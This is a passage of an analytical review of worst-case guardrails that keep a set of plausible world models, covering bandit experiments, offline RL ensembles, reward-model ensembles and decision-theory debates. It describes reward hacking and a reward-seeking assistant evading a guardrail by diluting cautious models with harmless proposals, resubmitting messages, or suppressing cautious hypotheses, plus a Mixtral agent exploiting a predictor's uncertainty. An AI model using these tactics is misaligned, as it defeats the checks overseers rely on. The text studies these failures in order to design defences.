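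In *WorldLLM* (2025), a language model wrote plain-language theories of a small text-based game. Some of the theories mentioned bears and wolves, which the game does not contain, so the language model could go beyond the data. But most theories included examples copied from the observed moves, and these examples improved predictions for familiar situations but worsened them for new ones. A worst-case rule depends most on hypotheses about what has not happened yet, and training a proposer to explain past data does little to produce them.

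### How a harmless model can push out a cautious one

A proposer can also change the set by adding to it. Suppose that after some correspondence the bank's models A, B and C have weights of 0.60, 0.34 and 0.06, where a weight is a model's prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. C again predicts that the message about the fee will probably deceive. With β = 0.95, the cumulative rule must add C because A and B total only 0.94. With α = 0.05, the ratio rule also keeps C, because 0.06 divided by the running total of 1 is above 0.05. The guardrail therefore blocks the message under either rule.

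The assistant now proposes a fourth model, which fits the correspondence well, has a weight of 0.40 and predicts no harm. The weights add up to 1.40, so the system divides each by 1.40.

| Model | Weight | Posterior before | Posterior after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.429 |
| New harmless model | 0.40 | not yet proposed | 0.286 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.340 | 0.243 |
| C (cautious) | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.043 |

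The first three models in the new ranking add up to 0.957, so the cumulative rule stops before it reaches C. The ratio rule also drops C, because 0.043 is below 0.05. The guardrail now allows the message, although no new letter has arrived and C explains the old letters as well as before.

Any weight above 0.20 would have been enough. The assistant could also have used several smaller models, but only if each outranked C. Twenty-one harmless models with weights of 0.01 would not have worked, because neither rule uses models ranked below C to exclude it.

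Statisticians call this effect *dilution*. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) explains that considering more models lowers the posterior of each one, including the true one, so experimenters must either leave out models that might matter or accept weaker conclusions. Experimenters have no stake in which model loses weight, but a reward-seeking assistant does, because it earns a point for every message that passes.

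The easiest way to produce a harmless model with a high weight is to reword an existing one. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) explains the standard remedy, which is to divide the prior equally among groups of similar models, then divide each group's share among its members. If the new model only rewords A, the two would share the prior that A had alone, and C would stay at 0.06. This doesn't help if the new model is a genuinely different account of how customers read.

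It also requires someone to decide which models are similar, and predictive success may not show which choice is right. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports a comparison by Moser and Hofmarcher of three priors on the same data, two of them designed to counter dilution. All three predicted about equally well, but they gave widely different probabilities that particular variables belonged in the model. This difference may not matter to an economist who only wants a forecast, but it matters for a worst-case rule because the rule's verdict depends on which models are in the set.

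Rewording C itself can also exclude it. If the proposer writes C as two equivalent programs with weights of 0.03 each, the ratio rule drops both, since 0.03 divided by 0.97 is only 0.031. The cumulative rule still admits one of them, because A and B together total less than 0.95. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* avoids such splitting by treating programs that agree on a specified set of cases as one. For a guardrail, those cases would have to include the dangerous ones. Otherwise, the system might merge C with a harmless model that differs from it only in the dangerous cases.

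### Defences against dilution

One could reply that the example misdescribes what happened. If the designers fix a prior over all possible models beforehand, the new model had its weight before anyone proposed it. On this view, C's posterior relative to these four models was always 0.043, and the earlier figure of 0.060 was an error caused by an incomplete list. If C should still count as plausible, the designers set the cutoff too high.

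The reply is correct for an ideal system that eventually finds every model. But a real system stops after a finite number of proposals, so an agent that chooses them can propose the harmless model and leave a cautious one undiscovered. Suppose there is a second cautious model, also with a weight of 0.40. If the proposer finds both new models, the cautious one easily enters the set and the guardrail blocks the message. If the proposer finds only the harmless one, the guardrail allows the message, even though the prior is the same.

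The prior also has to be fixed in practice. A program that stores the record and repeats it gives that record a probability of 1. If the record contains 100 yes-or-no answers that model A treats as coin tosses, A gives it a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰. A prior that penalises length can cancel the program's advantage, because storing the answers takes about 100 bits. A system that ranked proposals by fit alone would put the useless program first.

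A second defence is to compare each model with the best one instead of with a total. C's weight is a tenth of A's both before and after the proposal, so a rule that keeps every model with at least a twentieth of the best model's weight keeps C. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) states the general principle that adding a model does not change the ratios among the old ones. The guarantee still holds, under the same condition on the cutoff as for the ratio rule, because the best model's posterior is at most 1. The rule also does not need the sum over all models, which no one can compute for an infinite class.

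However, this rule admits more models, and a larger set tends to block more actions. Given 1,024 equally likely models, it would keep them all, while the ratio rule with α = 0.05 would keep 20. An agent can still remove C from the set by proposing a model with a weight above 1.20, which is twice A's. But that model would have to explain the data much better than A or have a much higher prior, which is harder than finding one more harmless model that does nearly as well.

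The strictest option is to let proposals add models to the set but never remove them, so that no proposal could lower the computed worst case. Only new data could then remove a model. The bank could do this by comparing each model's weight with the total weight of the models it had listed itself, and by updating both as letters arrive. C would stay at 0.06, and the new model would enter at 0.40.

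The drawback of the add-only rule is that proposals could raise the worst case without limit. A proposed model that predicted disaster from every reply would paralyse the assistant if it passed the cutoff, so the prior still has to keep such models out. A reward-seeking assistant would also have no reason to propose cautious models, since they could only reduce its reward. The rule prevents the assistant from weakening the set through proposals, but the bank would need to get cautious models from another source.

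### Searching for the cautious model on purpose

A proposer can search for cautious models directly rather than rely on finding one by chance. Bengio and colleagues listed this search among their open problems in 2024. For each proposed action, the system has to run an optimisation to find a cautious but plausible theory, which delays the action. They suggest *amortised inference*, which means training a neural network beforehand to generate good candidates, so that most of the computation is done before any action is proposed. The network could sample at a low "temperature", which makes the highest-scoring candidates even more likely to be chosen.

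With the bank's original posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a proposer that samples by posterior finds C in 2 per cent of its draws. One that samples by posterior times estimated risk finds C in 63 per cent, because C's product of 0.018 is the largest of the three. Halving the temperature squares these products and raises C's share to 79 per cent. Finding C only makes it a candidate, and it must still meet the cutoff to enter the set.

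These percentages assume that the network has learned the right scores. If it never generates C during training, nothing corrects the omission, so it may sample with high confidence from the cautious models it has learned and miss C, the model that matters. Bengio and colleagues think the approach is plausible but have not shown that it works for theories of the open world.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a further simplification, which is to search for short stories about what could go wrong instead of complete theories of the data. Complete theories are generally too large to search for, and people tell such stories when they consider a risky decision. For the bank, a story might be that a customer reads "no monthly fee", moves money out of the account and is charged. The proposer would not have to describe anything else about customers. But the existing bounds apply only to complete theories,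 and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to derive a bound for partial stories.

### An agent that looks for the gaps

The search failures considered so far happen by chance. But Bengio and colleagues also worried about agents that find loopholes in the risk estimator, and a search that misses some models leaves many loopholes. Suppose that for each wording of a deceptive message, the guardrail's search has a 1 per cent chance of missing every decisive model, independently of other wordings. An agent would then have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one wording that passes if it tried 100, and a 95 per cent chance if it tried 300. An error rate measured on ordinary messages would badly understate the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

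The agent may not even need to change the wording. If the guardrail makes 1,000 fresh proposals for each check, and each proposal has a 0.001 probability of finding C, the check misses C 37 per cent of the time. An assistant that submits the same message five times has a 90 per cent chance of getting it through at least once. The bank can remove most of this advantage by keeping every cautious model that any check has found, as the add-only rule allows. The first submission still passes 37 per cent of the time, but once a check has found C, repeating the message no longer helps.

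The danger is greater if the assistant is the proposer, or shares a neural network with it. Proposing a cautious hypothesis tends to lower the assistant's reward, so reward training makes such hypotheses rarer. If the chance of proposing C falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the chance that 5,000 proposals all miss it rises from 0.7 per cent to 61 per cent. Everything the assistant does propose may still be true and well supported, in which case an auditor who read only the proposals would find nothing wrong.

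The bank could therefore take the job of proposing models away from the assistant, or add a second proposer with the opposite incentive. The second proposer would earn a point for each model that predicts a violation and is probable enough to pass the cutoff. If models can be added to the set but not removed, the assistant could not undo the second proposer's additions. The likely failure would then be overcaution, because the second proposer would earn points for alarming models that pass the cutoff whether or not they are true.

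### The Explainer and the Predictor

In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, a component called the Explainer generates a small set of statements that might help answer a question, sometimes with a diagram of how they depend on one another. A separate component, the Predictor, assigns the probabilities. For the message about the fee, the Explainer might generate "readers take this sentence as unconditional", and the Predictor would estimate how likely that is and how likely deception would be if it were true or if it were false. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results.

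Proposing a statement does not make it more probable in this design. If the Predictor were perfectly consistent, the choice of statements wouldn't matter. With the bank's figures, the statement about careless readers has a probability of 0.02 and, if true, leads to deception with probability 0.90. If it is false, the probability of deception is 0.0108. The total is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.0108, or 0.0286, and a consistent Predictor would give the same figure without the Explainer's help. A real Predictor might give 0.011 when asked directly and reach 0.0286 only after considering the statement. The Explainer's omissions matter to the extent that the Predictor is inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency.

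When the data record that somebody made a claim, the Explainer must include the hypothesis that the claim is true. If a customer wrote "nobody told me about the minimum balance", the system has to consider whether that is so. This rule protects against ignoring a danger that someone has pointed out, but the system can still overlook one that nobody has mentioned.

Training does not reward either component for consequences, so neither has the assistant's motive to leave out cautious hypotheses. But the Explainer was designed for an average. A worst-case rule would require it to search for statements that predict harm, and omitting one could change the result far more than it would in an average.

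Bengio and colleagues concede that the network may contain beliefs that are never expressed as statements. Its hidden layers could hold information about a danger that appears in no explanation, and their definition of a suitably cautious Predictor permits this. They reply that a hidden goal would need many coordinated errors to cause the harms they have in mind, and that such patterns should be rare among the predictors that training can produce. This reply addresses deliberate steering, but their safety theorem doesn't cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. If the Explainer happens never to propose a particular cautious hypothesis, that is a mistake of this kind, so the theorem doesn't limit how often it occurs.

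## What experiments show about narrow, wide and learned sets of models

In small simulated worlds where the true model is known, researchers have measured how much useful work a wide plausible set blocks and how much harm a narrow one allows. The theorems do not show these amounts. Researchers have also tested sets of neural networks, which stand in for the plausible set when nobody can list the models.

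### The exploding bandit

In their 2025 conference paper on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues tested the ratio rule in a simulated bandit game, a row of ten slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each arm has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. An arm's expected reward is the number of paying features it has, and the actual reward varies around that number with a standard deviation of 1. The computer draws new features and a new hidden list for each episode, which lasts at most 25 steps.

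Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a world model. The agent gives them equal priors and updates their posteriors after every reward.

If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the expected reward of the best arm, averaged over random games, or about 4.1. Pulling an arm with two features that add reward causes an explosion about 2 per cent of the time, and pulling one with four does so about 45 per cent of the time. Bengio and colleagues made the arms with the highest rewards the most dangerous so that the game would imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

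The agent picks arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward. Before each pick, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a cutoff *C*. If no arm is left, the episode ends. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of *C*. They plotted most of the results and gave few exact figures.

| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with *C* | Result |
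|---|---|---|
| True model | The risk under the hidden list | Almost no explosions if *C* is small enough, many at *C* = 0.1 |
| Average | The average risk, weighted by posterior | No explosions at small *C*, frequent ones at larger *C* |
| Ratio rule | The highest risk in the plausible set | Depends strongly on α |
| Largest product | The risk under the model with the largest product of posterior and risk | About as cautious as the ratio rule with a low α |

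The first guardrail is a benchmark that no real system could use, because it requires access to the hidden list. Even this guardrail allows many explosions at *C* = 0.1, because 25 actions with a risk of 0.1 each would cause an explosion in 93 per cent of episodes.

With α near 0, the ratio rule's set was large and the guardrail rejected almost every action. There were few explosions and little reward, even at the larger values of *C*, because the highest risk estimate in the set tended to exceed the true risk. With α near 1, the set shrank towards the single most probable model, so the guardrail rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. The riskier play earned more reward up to a point, but at *C* = 0.1 and high α, explosions ended episodes so early that the reward fell.

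For intermediate values of α, the ratio rule performed much like the averaging rule, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. This is weak support for the worst-case rule, but the game was unusually favorable to averaging. The computer drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the average risk was correct given the evidence. The main argument for a worst-case rule is that priors may be wrong, and the game did not test a wrong prior.

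### A good average that hides the dangerous cases

In a second test, the agent chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions. Bengio and colleagues measured how often the highest estimate in the ratio rule's set was at least as high as the true risk. Their theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is about 90 per cent for α = 0.0001 but negative, and so no guarantee at all, above α = 0.001. At larger values of α, the measured frequency was far higher than the guarantee.

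With a large α, the set usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 0.5. The high overall frequency of overestimates came from the safer actions. A likely reason is that a small set contains models with fairly typical estimates, which tend to be too high for a safe action and too low for a dangerous one. A designer who checked a guardrail only by its overall frequency of overestimates could therefore approve a set that underestimates the risk of dangerous actions.

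The class included the true model by construction, and it had only 1,024 models, so a computer could calculate every posterior exactly. The agent also favoured dangerous arms only for their reward, and did not try to weaken the guardrail by choosing arms whose results would change the plausible set.

### Sets built around an estimate

If the unknown is a table of probabilities, there are infinitely many possible models, and researchers usually define the plausible set as a region around the best estimate. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) compares three ways to choose such regions for robust Markov decision processes.

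The standard method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far observed frequencies are likely to stray from the true probabilities. It needs no prior, but it produces wide sets of models. With five outcomes, one action, 100 observations and 95 per cent confidence, the worst-case model can move about 0.20 of the probability from the best outcome to the worst. If the outcomes are worth 1 to 5 points, this can lower the expected value by 0.8 points.

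The second method starts from a prior. It draws 1,000 samples from the posterior and finds the smallest region around the average model that contains the required share of them.

Petrik and Russell's method, RSVF, only requires the region to contain a model that is at least as pessimistic as the truth for the plan under consideration. The region doesn't have to contain the true model itself. This is the weaker form of coverage, and it allows a smaller region. Because the best plan depends on the region and the region depends on the plan, the method alternates between updating the two until they are consistent with each other.

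In the first test, a single action led to one of five states worth 1 to 5 points. The methods had to compute a lower bound on the value that would hold with 95 per cent confidence, so a region of exactly the right width should give a bound that fails about 5 per cent of the time. The first two methods never failed over 200 simulated datasets, so their regions were wider than necessary. RSVF failed about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. Using the average model alone gave the tightest estimates but no meaningful guarantee.

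The researchers then tried two problems with many steps. One was RiverSwim, a standard test problem, with 100 repetitions. The other was a pest-control model with 20 population levels and a choice at each step of whether to treat. RSVF again gave the tightest bounds of the three methods, but none of the methods ever failed, so all three were still too cautious by their own standard.

These tests measure width against a stated target, which the bandit experiment does only in part. The Bayesian region was only slightly tighter than the standard one in RiverSwim, where the prior carried little information, and much tighter in the tests with an informative prior. But in the single-action tests, the researchers generated the true probabilities from the prior that the Bayesian methods used, so that prior was correct. An informative prior that was wrong would also produce a tight region, but the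 region might exclude the true probabilities.

### Ensembles of learned simulators

For a robot or a game with many variables, the world models are usually neural networks. Researchers train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points. Where the networks disagree, the data probably don't determine the answer.

Offline reinforcement learning makes heavy use of this idea. The agent has a fixed record of past behaviour and learns a policy from it without trying anything new. It can practise in a learned simulator, but the simulator may be wrong about situations outside the record, and the agent may learn to exploit its mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of the usual remedy, found in methods such as MOPO:

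> adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty of the simulator

Suppose an action has a predicted reward of 1 and the networks' disagreement about it is 0.4. With λ = 1 the adjusted reward is 0.6, and with λ = 3 it is −0.2, so the agent avoids the action. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) treats this penalty as a softened version of the worst-case problem over a set of models, in which λ controls the degree of pessimism. Choosing λ is therefore much like choosing α.

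Disagreement is harder to measure than the formula implies. The 2025 paper points out that the variance of an ensemble's predictions reflects both randomness in the world and ignorance about it. For example, a fair die is unpredictable, but more data would not make it easier to predict, and there is no reason to add more models of it to the plausible set. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that penalties based on noisy estimates cause problems during training.

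*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties and found that ensemble variance followed the simulator's true error most closely in a test with a simulated hopping robot. The effect of adding more networks depended strongly on the penalty. The paper also found that successful penalties can be small far from the recorded data, where all the networks agree. This is harmless if the networks have generalised correctly, but the penalty is also small if they have all made the same mistake.

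Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) try to avoid a fixed penalty in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*. They argue that subtracting uncertainty from reward can cause unexpected trade-offs because the two are different kinds of quantity. Instead, they keep a probability distribution over simulators and sample from it with a bias towards pessimistic ones, which puts their method between the average and the worst case.

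Choosing λ was still difficult in 2026. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that penalties need careful tuning and may restrict later exploration. Its method, HiP3, trains policies ranging from optimistic to pessimistic and selects among them according to the situation once the agent starts to act. This may suit an agent whose only task is to earn reward. In a guardrail, however, the selection would set the level of caution, so the designers would have to prevent an agent that gains from less caution from controlling it.

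### Reward models and the errors they share

Researchers have also tested ensembles directly against an optimiser that exploits their mistakes. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a network that has learned from human comparisons to score answers. If training optimises this score too hard, the language model learns to give answers that score well but that people would dislike, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

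Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score works like a worst-case rule. It prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one of the five models does not overrate the answer, so it again depends on coverage.

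The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to provide the "true" score. It labelled the training data for the smaller models, which had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The language model under training had 1.4 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 sampled answers. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Choosing answers by the ensemble's lowest score or with a penalty for disagreement led to no overoptimisation, but choosing by the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

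They then used the ensemble to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Both cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Using four reward models instead of three noticeably improved results, but a fifth usually added little.

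These results are encouraging for small sets. Most reasonable weights for the disagreement penalty also worked, whereas in offline reinforcement learning, the need to tune such weights is a common complaint. But the five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. Only the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer differed, so a mistake from the pretrained network could affect all five.

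In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each network five times for each of three tasks. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, with each group of five sharing a pretrained network.

The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones for a summarisation task had an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks, so similar accuracy on past data did not ensure that models would agree on new cases.

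More varied ensembles did better. In the summarisation task, the answer that an ensemble of five separately pretrained models chose as best beat the original language model's answer 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3 per cent for the average single model. Taking the lowest of the five scores was generally worse than the other ways of combining them, although it did slightly better than the average with smaller models on one task.

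The more serious finding is that all five members could be wrong together. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five reward hacks that even the separately pretrained ensembles did not prevent:

- In a chat task, about half of the answers turned into lists, compared with 8 per cent in the training data.
- In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length.
- The same summaries also copied about twice as much from the source.
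- In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out most of the specific numbers, which made errors less likely.

No way of combining the scores can correct a mistake that every ensemble member makes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training data but underestimate it far from that data. Optimisation moves the answers far from the data, to places where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

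They also found that a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models missed some of the hacking, while a separate language model detected more. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. They used a reward model in place of human judgement, and the same model labelled the training data, so their setup could not reveal biases that this model and the ensemble shared but people did not.

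Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation ensembles need or to make them more varied. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single network with three output layers performed similarly to three separate reward models. The single network saves computation, but the result also suggests that the separate models had added little useful variety in that test. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews further designs, cites work that stresses diversity in the reward signals, and warns that single reward models can inherit systematic biases.

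For a worst-case safety rule, the number of models is a poor measure of how wide the set is, because five networks that share a blind spot protect against it no better than one does.

### An agent that exploits a predictor's doubts

Another way to limit an agent is to keep it close to a model of how trusted people behave. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this can fail when the model is a Bayesian average. The average must give some probability to actions that people would never take, because the data cannot rule them out, and an agent can seek out those actions.

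The proof uses a copy much like the zero-reward copy in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. This copy matches a model of the human until some unprecedented event, then acts to maximise the agent's reward. Because the copy keeps its weight in the average, the agent can behave like the copy after the event while staying close to the average. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

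The researchers used Mixtral, a language model, as both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with a reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how positive the tone of the student's replies was. They also limited how far the teacher could depart from the original Mixtral, to a total of 10 or 20 nats (a unit of information) over a conversation of 256 tokens, or word fragments. A limit of 10 nats lets the teacher always behave in a way that the original Mixtral would in only about one in 22,000 conversations.

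The trained teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early to establish the pattern and then little to continue it. With 10 nats, it shifted toward the same behavior with moderate success.

GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 88.7 per cent of the time and to those of the 10-nat teacher 84.7 per cent. These figures come from three training runs at each budget. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run because that agent had learned to earn much less reward.

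The agent playing the teacher never exceeded its budget relative to Mixtral. But Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 of the human conversations that Mixtral learned to imitate, so the agent had probably departed further from the people than from Mixtral. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget the same, the agent was silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20.

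The paper does not claim to confirm the theorem, which concerns an ideal predictor and a far stronger agent. The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an optimiser can exploit a predictor's slight uncertainty to reach a simple behaviour that people would not show.

They propose replacing the average with the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which uses the lowest probability that any model in the plausible set assigns. If the set contains the true model of the people, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the people.

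Cohen and colleagues could not test this solution, because nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a large language model. They consider an ensemble a possible step towards it, but they are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant parts of the posterior. That argument would be hard to make, given the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

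### Influence and incentive in the same test

An agent can threaten the plausible set if it has both the means and a reason to change it. These experiments test the two conditions separately.

| Experiment | Can the agent's actions change the set? | Does the agent gain from its gaps? | Is the true model in the set or class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bandit | Yes, through the rewards it observes | It does not plan to | Yes, in the class by construction |
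| Ensembles of simulators | No, the record is fixed | Yes, in simulated reward | Unknown |
| Ensembles of reward models | No, people train them beforehand | Yes | No, for the shared errors |
| Mixtral teacher | No, the predictor is fixed | Yes | Unknown |

None of these experiments gives a capable agent both an incentive and a way to narrow the set. Coste and colleagues come closest to raising the question. Their experiment keeps the reward models fixed, and they ask whether ensembles would help as much if people regularly retrained the reward models on new data while the language model was training. The language model's answers would then affect which reward models it faced next.

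The exploding bandit would need only a few changes to test the combination. Researchers could reward the agent for each arm pull the guardrail allows, and let it plan all 25 steps knowing the guardrail's update rule. They could count how often a cautious model leaves the set, compared with an agent that ignores its effect on the guardrail. A second version could leave the true list out of the class, so that the proven limit gave no protection. A third could let the agent propose models and try to dilute the cautious ones.

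Even then, the agent would be searching a game with only 1,024 world models. The language models in these experiments were far weaker than those of 2026, and the experiments gave them no description of the guardrail. A system that understands how its guardrail selects world models might influence the set in ways that the designers of a small game would not think to include.

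## Philosophical arguments over whether evidence alone can fix the boundary

The experiments measured the harm and lost reward at each cutoff, but someone still had to decide which combination was acceptable. Decision theorists and philosophers of science argued about this kind of choice long before anyone proposed a worst-case rule for AI. They usually use a set of probability distributions instead of world models, and economists call the uncertainty it represents *ambiguity*. Many of their theories evaluate an option by its lowest expected value over the set, but they differ on where the set comes from.

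### How reliable a probability has to be

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making*, imagine Miss Julie, who can bet on several tennis matches. She knows both players in one match well and expects an even contest. In another, she knows nothing about either player. If pressed, she would give each player a probability of one half in both matches, yet she might sensibly accept a bet on the first match and refuse the same bet on the second, which a single probability can't explain.

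In Gärdenfors and Sahlin's account, a decision-maker considers many probability distributions possible, and her information supports some better than others. They call this support *epistemic reliability*. She chooses a minimum level of reliability, ignores every distribution below it, and picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value over the rest.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bet wins 30 or loses 20. For the familiar match, the sufficiently reliable probabilities of winning run from 0.45 to 0.55, so the worst expected value is 0.45 × 30 − 0.55 × 20 = 2.5 and she accepts. For the unfamiliar match, they run from 0.1 to 0.9, so the worst expected value is 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 20 = −15 and she refuses.

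She ranks the distributions by reliability using her evidence, but the minimum reliability she requires depends on her attitude to risk. A high minimum is the bold choice, because it leaves few distributions and increases the risk of ignoring the right one. If she kept only the probability of one half, both bets would be worth 5 and she would take both. A bolder bettor could do this with the same information without misreading it. In this theory, the decision maker therefore sets the boundary. If reliability is measured by posterior probability, the theory works much like the threshold rules for world models.

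### A set inferred from choices

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), derive the set from a person's choices. They prove that anyone whose ranking of uncertain prospects meets certain conditions chooses as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of distributions.

Two of the conditions distinguish the theory from ordinary expected utility. Under *uncertainty aversion*, a person who is indifferent between two prospects likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Under *certainty independence*, mixing both prospects with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference between them. The other conditions, such as that preferences be complete and consistent, are more familiar.

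An urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls illustrates how the set follows from choices. Suppose a winning bet on either colour pays 1, and Anna values each bet at 0.4. Her set of probabilities for black then runs from 0.4 to 0.6. She values letting a fair coin pick her colour at 0.5, because that gives her an even chance whatever the urn contains. Ben has the same information, and neither of them is mistaken about the urn, but he values each bet at only 0.3, so his set runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

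Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the choices determine the set uniquely, unless the person is indifferent among all prospects. But this assumes that the person considers only the worst case. Anna's choices also fit someone who considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible and gives the worst case a weight of 0.6 and the best case a weight of 0.4. A bet on either colour is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the two descriptions agree on every bet about this urn. Anna's set reflects both what she believes and how cautious she is, so an expert could not check it using only evidence about the urn.

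In effect, whoever has the preferences sets the boundary. The theorem is therefore a poor guide for someone who has not yet decided which dangers to guard against, because they have not made the choices that would determine the set. Designers could still use it indirectly by asking people to judge simple bets, inferring the set from their answers, and applying it to harder cases.

### Keeping the models that fit well enough

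A rule that keeps models according to how well they fit the data seems to come closer to fixing the boundary by evidence alone. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) uses a likelihood-ratio test. The agent keeps a theory if the data are at least α times as probable under that theory as under the best-fitting one. It repeats the test after every observation, so a theory that failed earlier can return.

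They apply the test to investors who learn from American stock returns how much more stocks earn, on average, than a safe asset. Annual returns have a standard deviation of 19 per cent. An α of 0.15 corresponds to rejecting theories at the 5 per cent significance level of classical statistics, and an α of 0.08 to the 2.5 per cent level. Their formulas imply that after 35 years of data, an investor with an α of 0.15 considers every average within about 6.3 percentage points of the estimate, and one with an α of 0.08 considers every average within about 7.2.

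Suppose the estimated advantage of stocks is 7 per cent a year. An investor with a short horizon who uses the 5 per cent significance level buys stocks, because even the worst average in the set is slightly positive. One who uses the 2.5 per cent level stays out. Both have seen the same returns, and both levels are conventional.

More data reduce the difference. In Epstein and Schneider's calculation, the investor with the 5 per cent level holds 5.8 per cent of wealth in stocks at the end of 1976 and 59.3 per cent at the end of 2004. But they argue that in a complicated environment, the range of plausible probabilities may never shrink to a single value, no matter how much data arrive.

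Their illustration is a series of urns with five balls each. A single coin toss fixes the colour of one ball in every urn. Each period, a new administrator chooses the colours of the other four, which must include both colours. After many draws, the agent can learn the colour set by the coin, but it can't learn anything about the next administrator's choices from past ones. If the coin sets black, each urn has between two and four black balls, so the chance that the next ball is black could still be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

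Someone must decide beforehand which features of the world can be learned, like the coin's ball, and which cannot, like the administrators' choices. Epstein and Schneider say that their model takes this division as given, and that the facts do not uniquely determine the agent's set of likelihoods. They also assume that the same memoryless mechanism produces the data in every period. This assumption excludes models that match the record perfectly until some future date and then predict disaster. No test of fit could reject those models. The boundary therefore depends on whoever sets α, decides what can be learned, and judges that the world will not change in this way.

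In *Learning under Ambiguity*, Heyen (2014) examines the practice of rejecting theories after seeing the evidence. An example shows why this can cause problems. Suppose each of two urns contains either 40 or 60 per cent black balls. A fair coin determined the percentage in one urn, but the agent has no idea how the percentage in the other was chosen. Five black balls in a row are then drawn from each urn.

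The data are 0.13 times as probable under the 40 per cent theory as under the 60 per cent theory. This is below the cutoff of α = 0.15, so the agent drops the 40 per cent theory for the unexplained urn and values a bet on black at 0.60. For the urn with the coin, the agent uses Bayes' rule and values the same bet at 0.577. The agent is supposed to dislike ambiguity, but it now prefers the urn it knows less about because the cutoff reduces a small remaining doubt to zero.

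### Models that are hard to tell apart

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent study decision makers who have one working model but do not fully trust it. *Robust estimation and control under commitment* defines a set of alternatives to the working model by limiting their *relative entropy*. Relative entropy is how much the data would favour an alternative over the working model, on average, if the alternative were true, measured by the log likelihood ratio. When it is small, the two models are hard to tell apart statistically.

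*Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) uses detection error probabilities to decide how far the set should extend. A detection error probability is the chance that a statistician, given a sample from one of two models, will misidentify which one produced it, averaged over the two cases. It is 0.5 if the statistician can only guess, and it falls towards zero as the models become easier to distinguish. This approach is sensible because there is little reason to fear a model that the existing data would almost certainly have ruled out.

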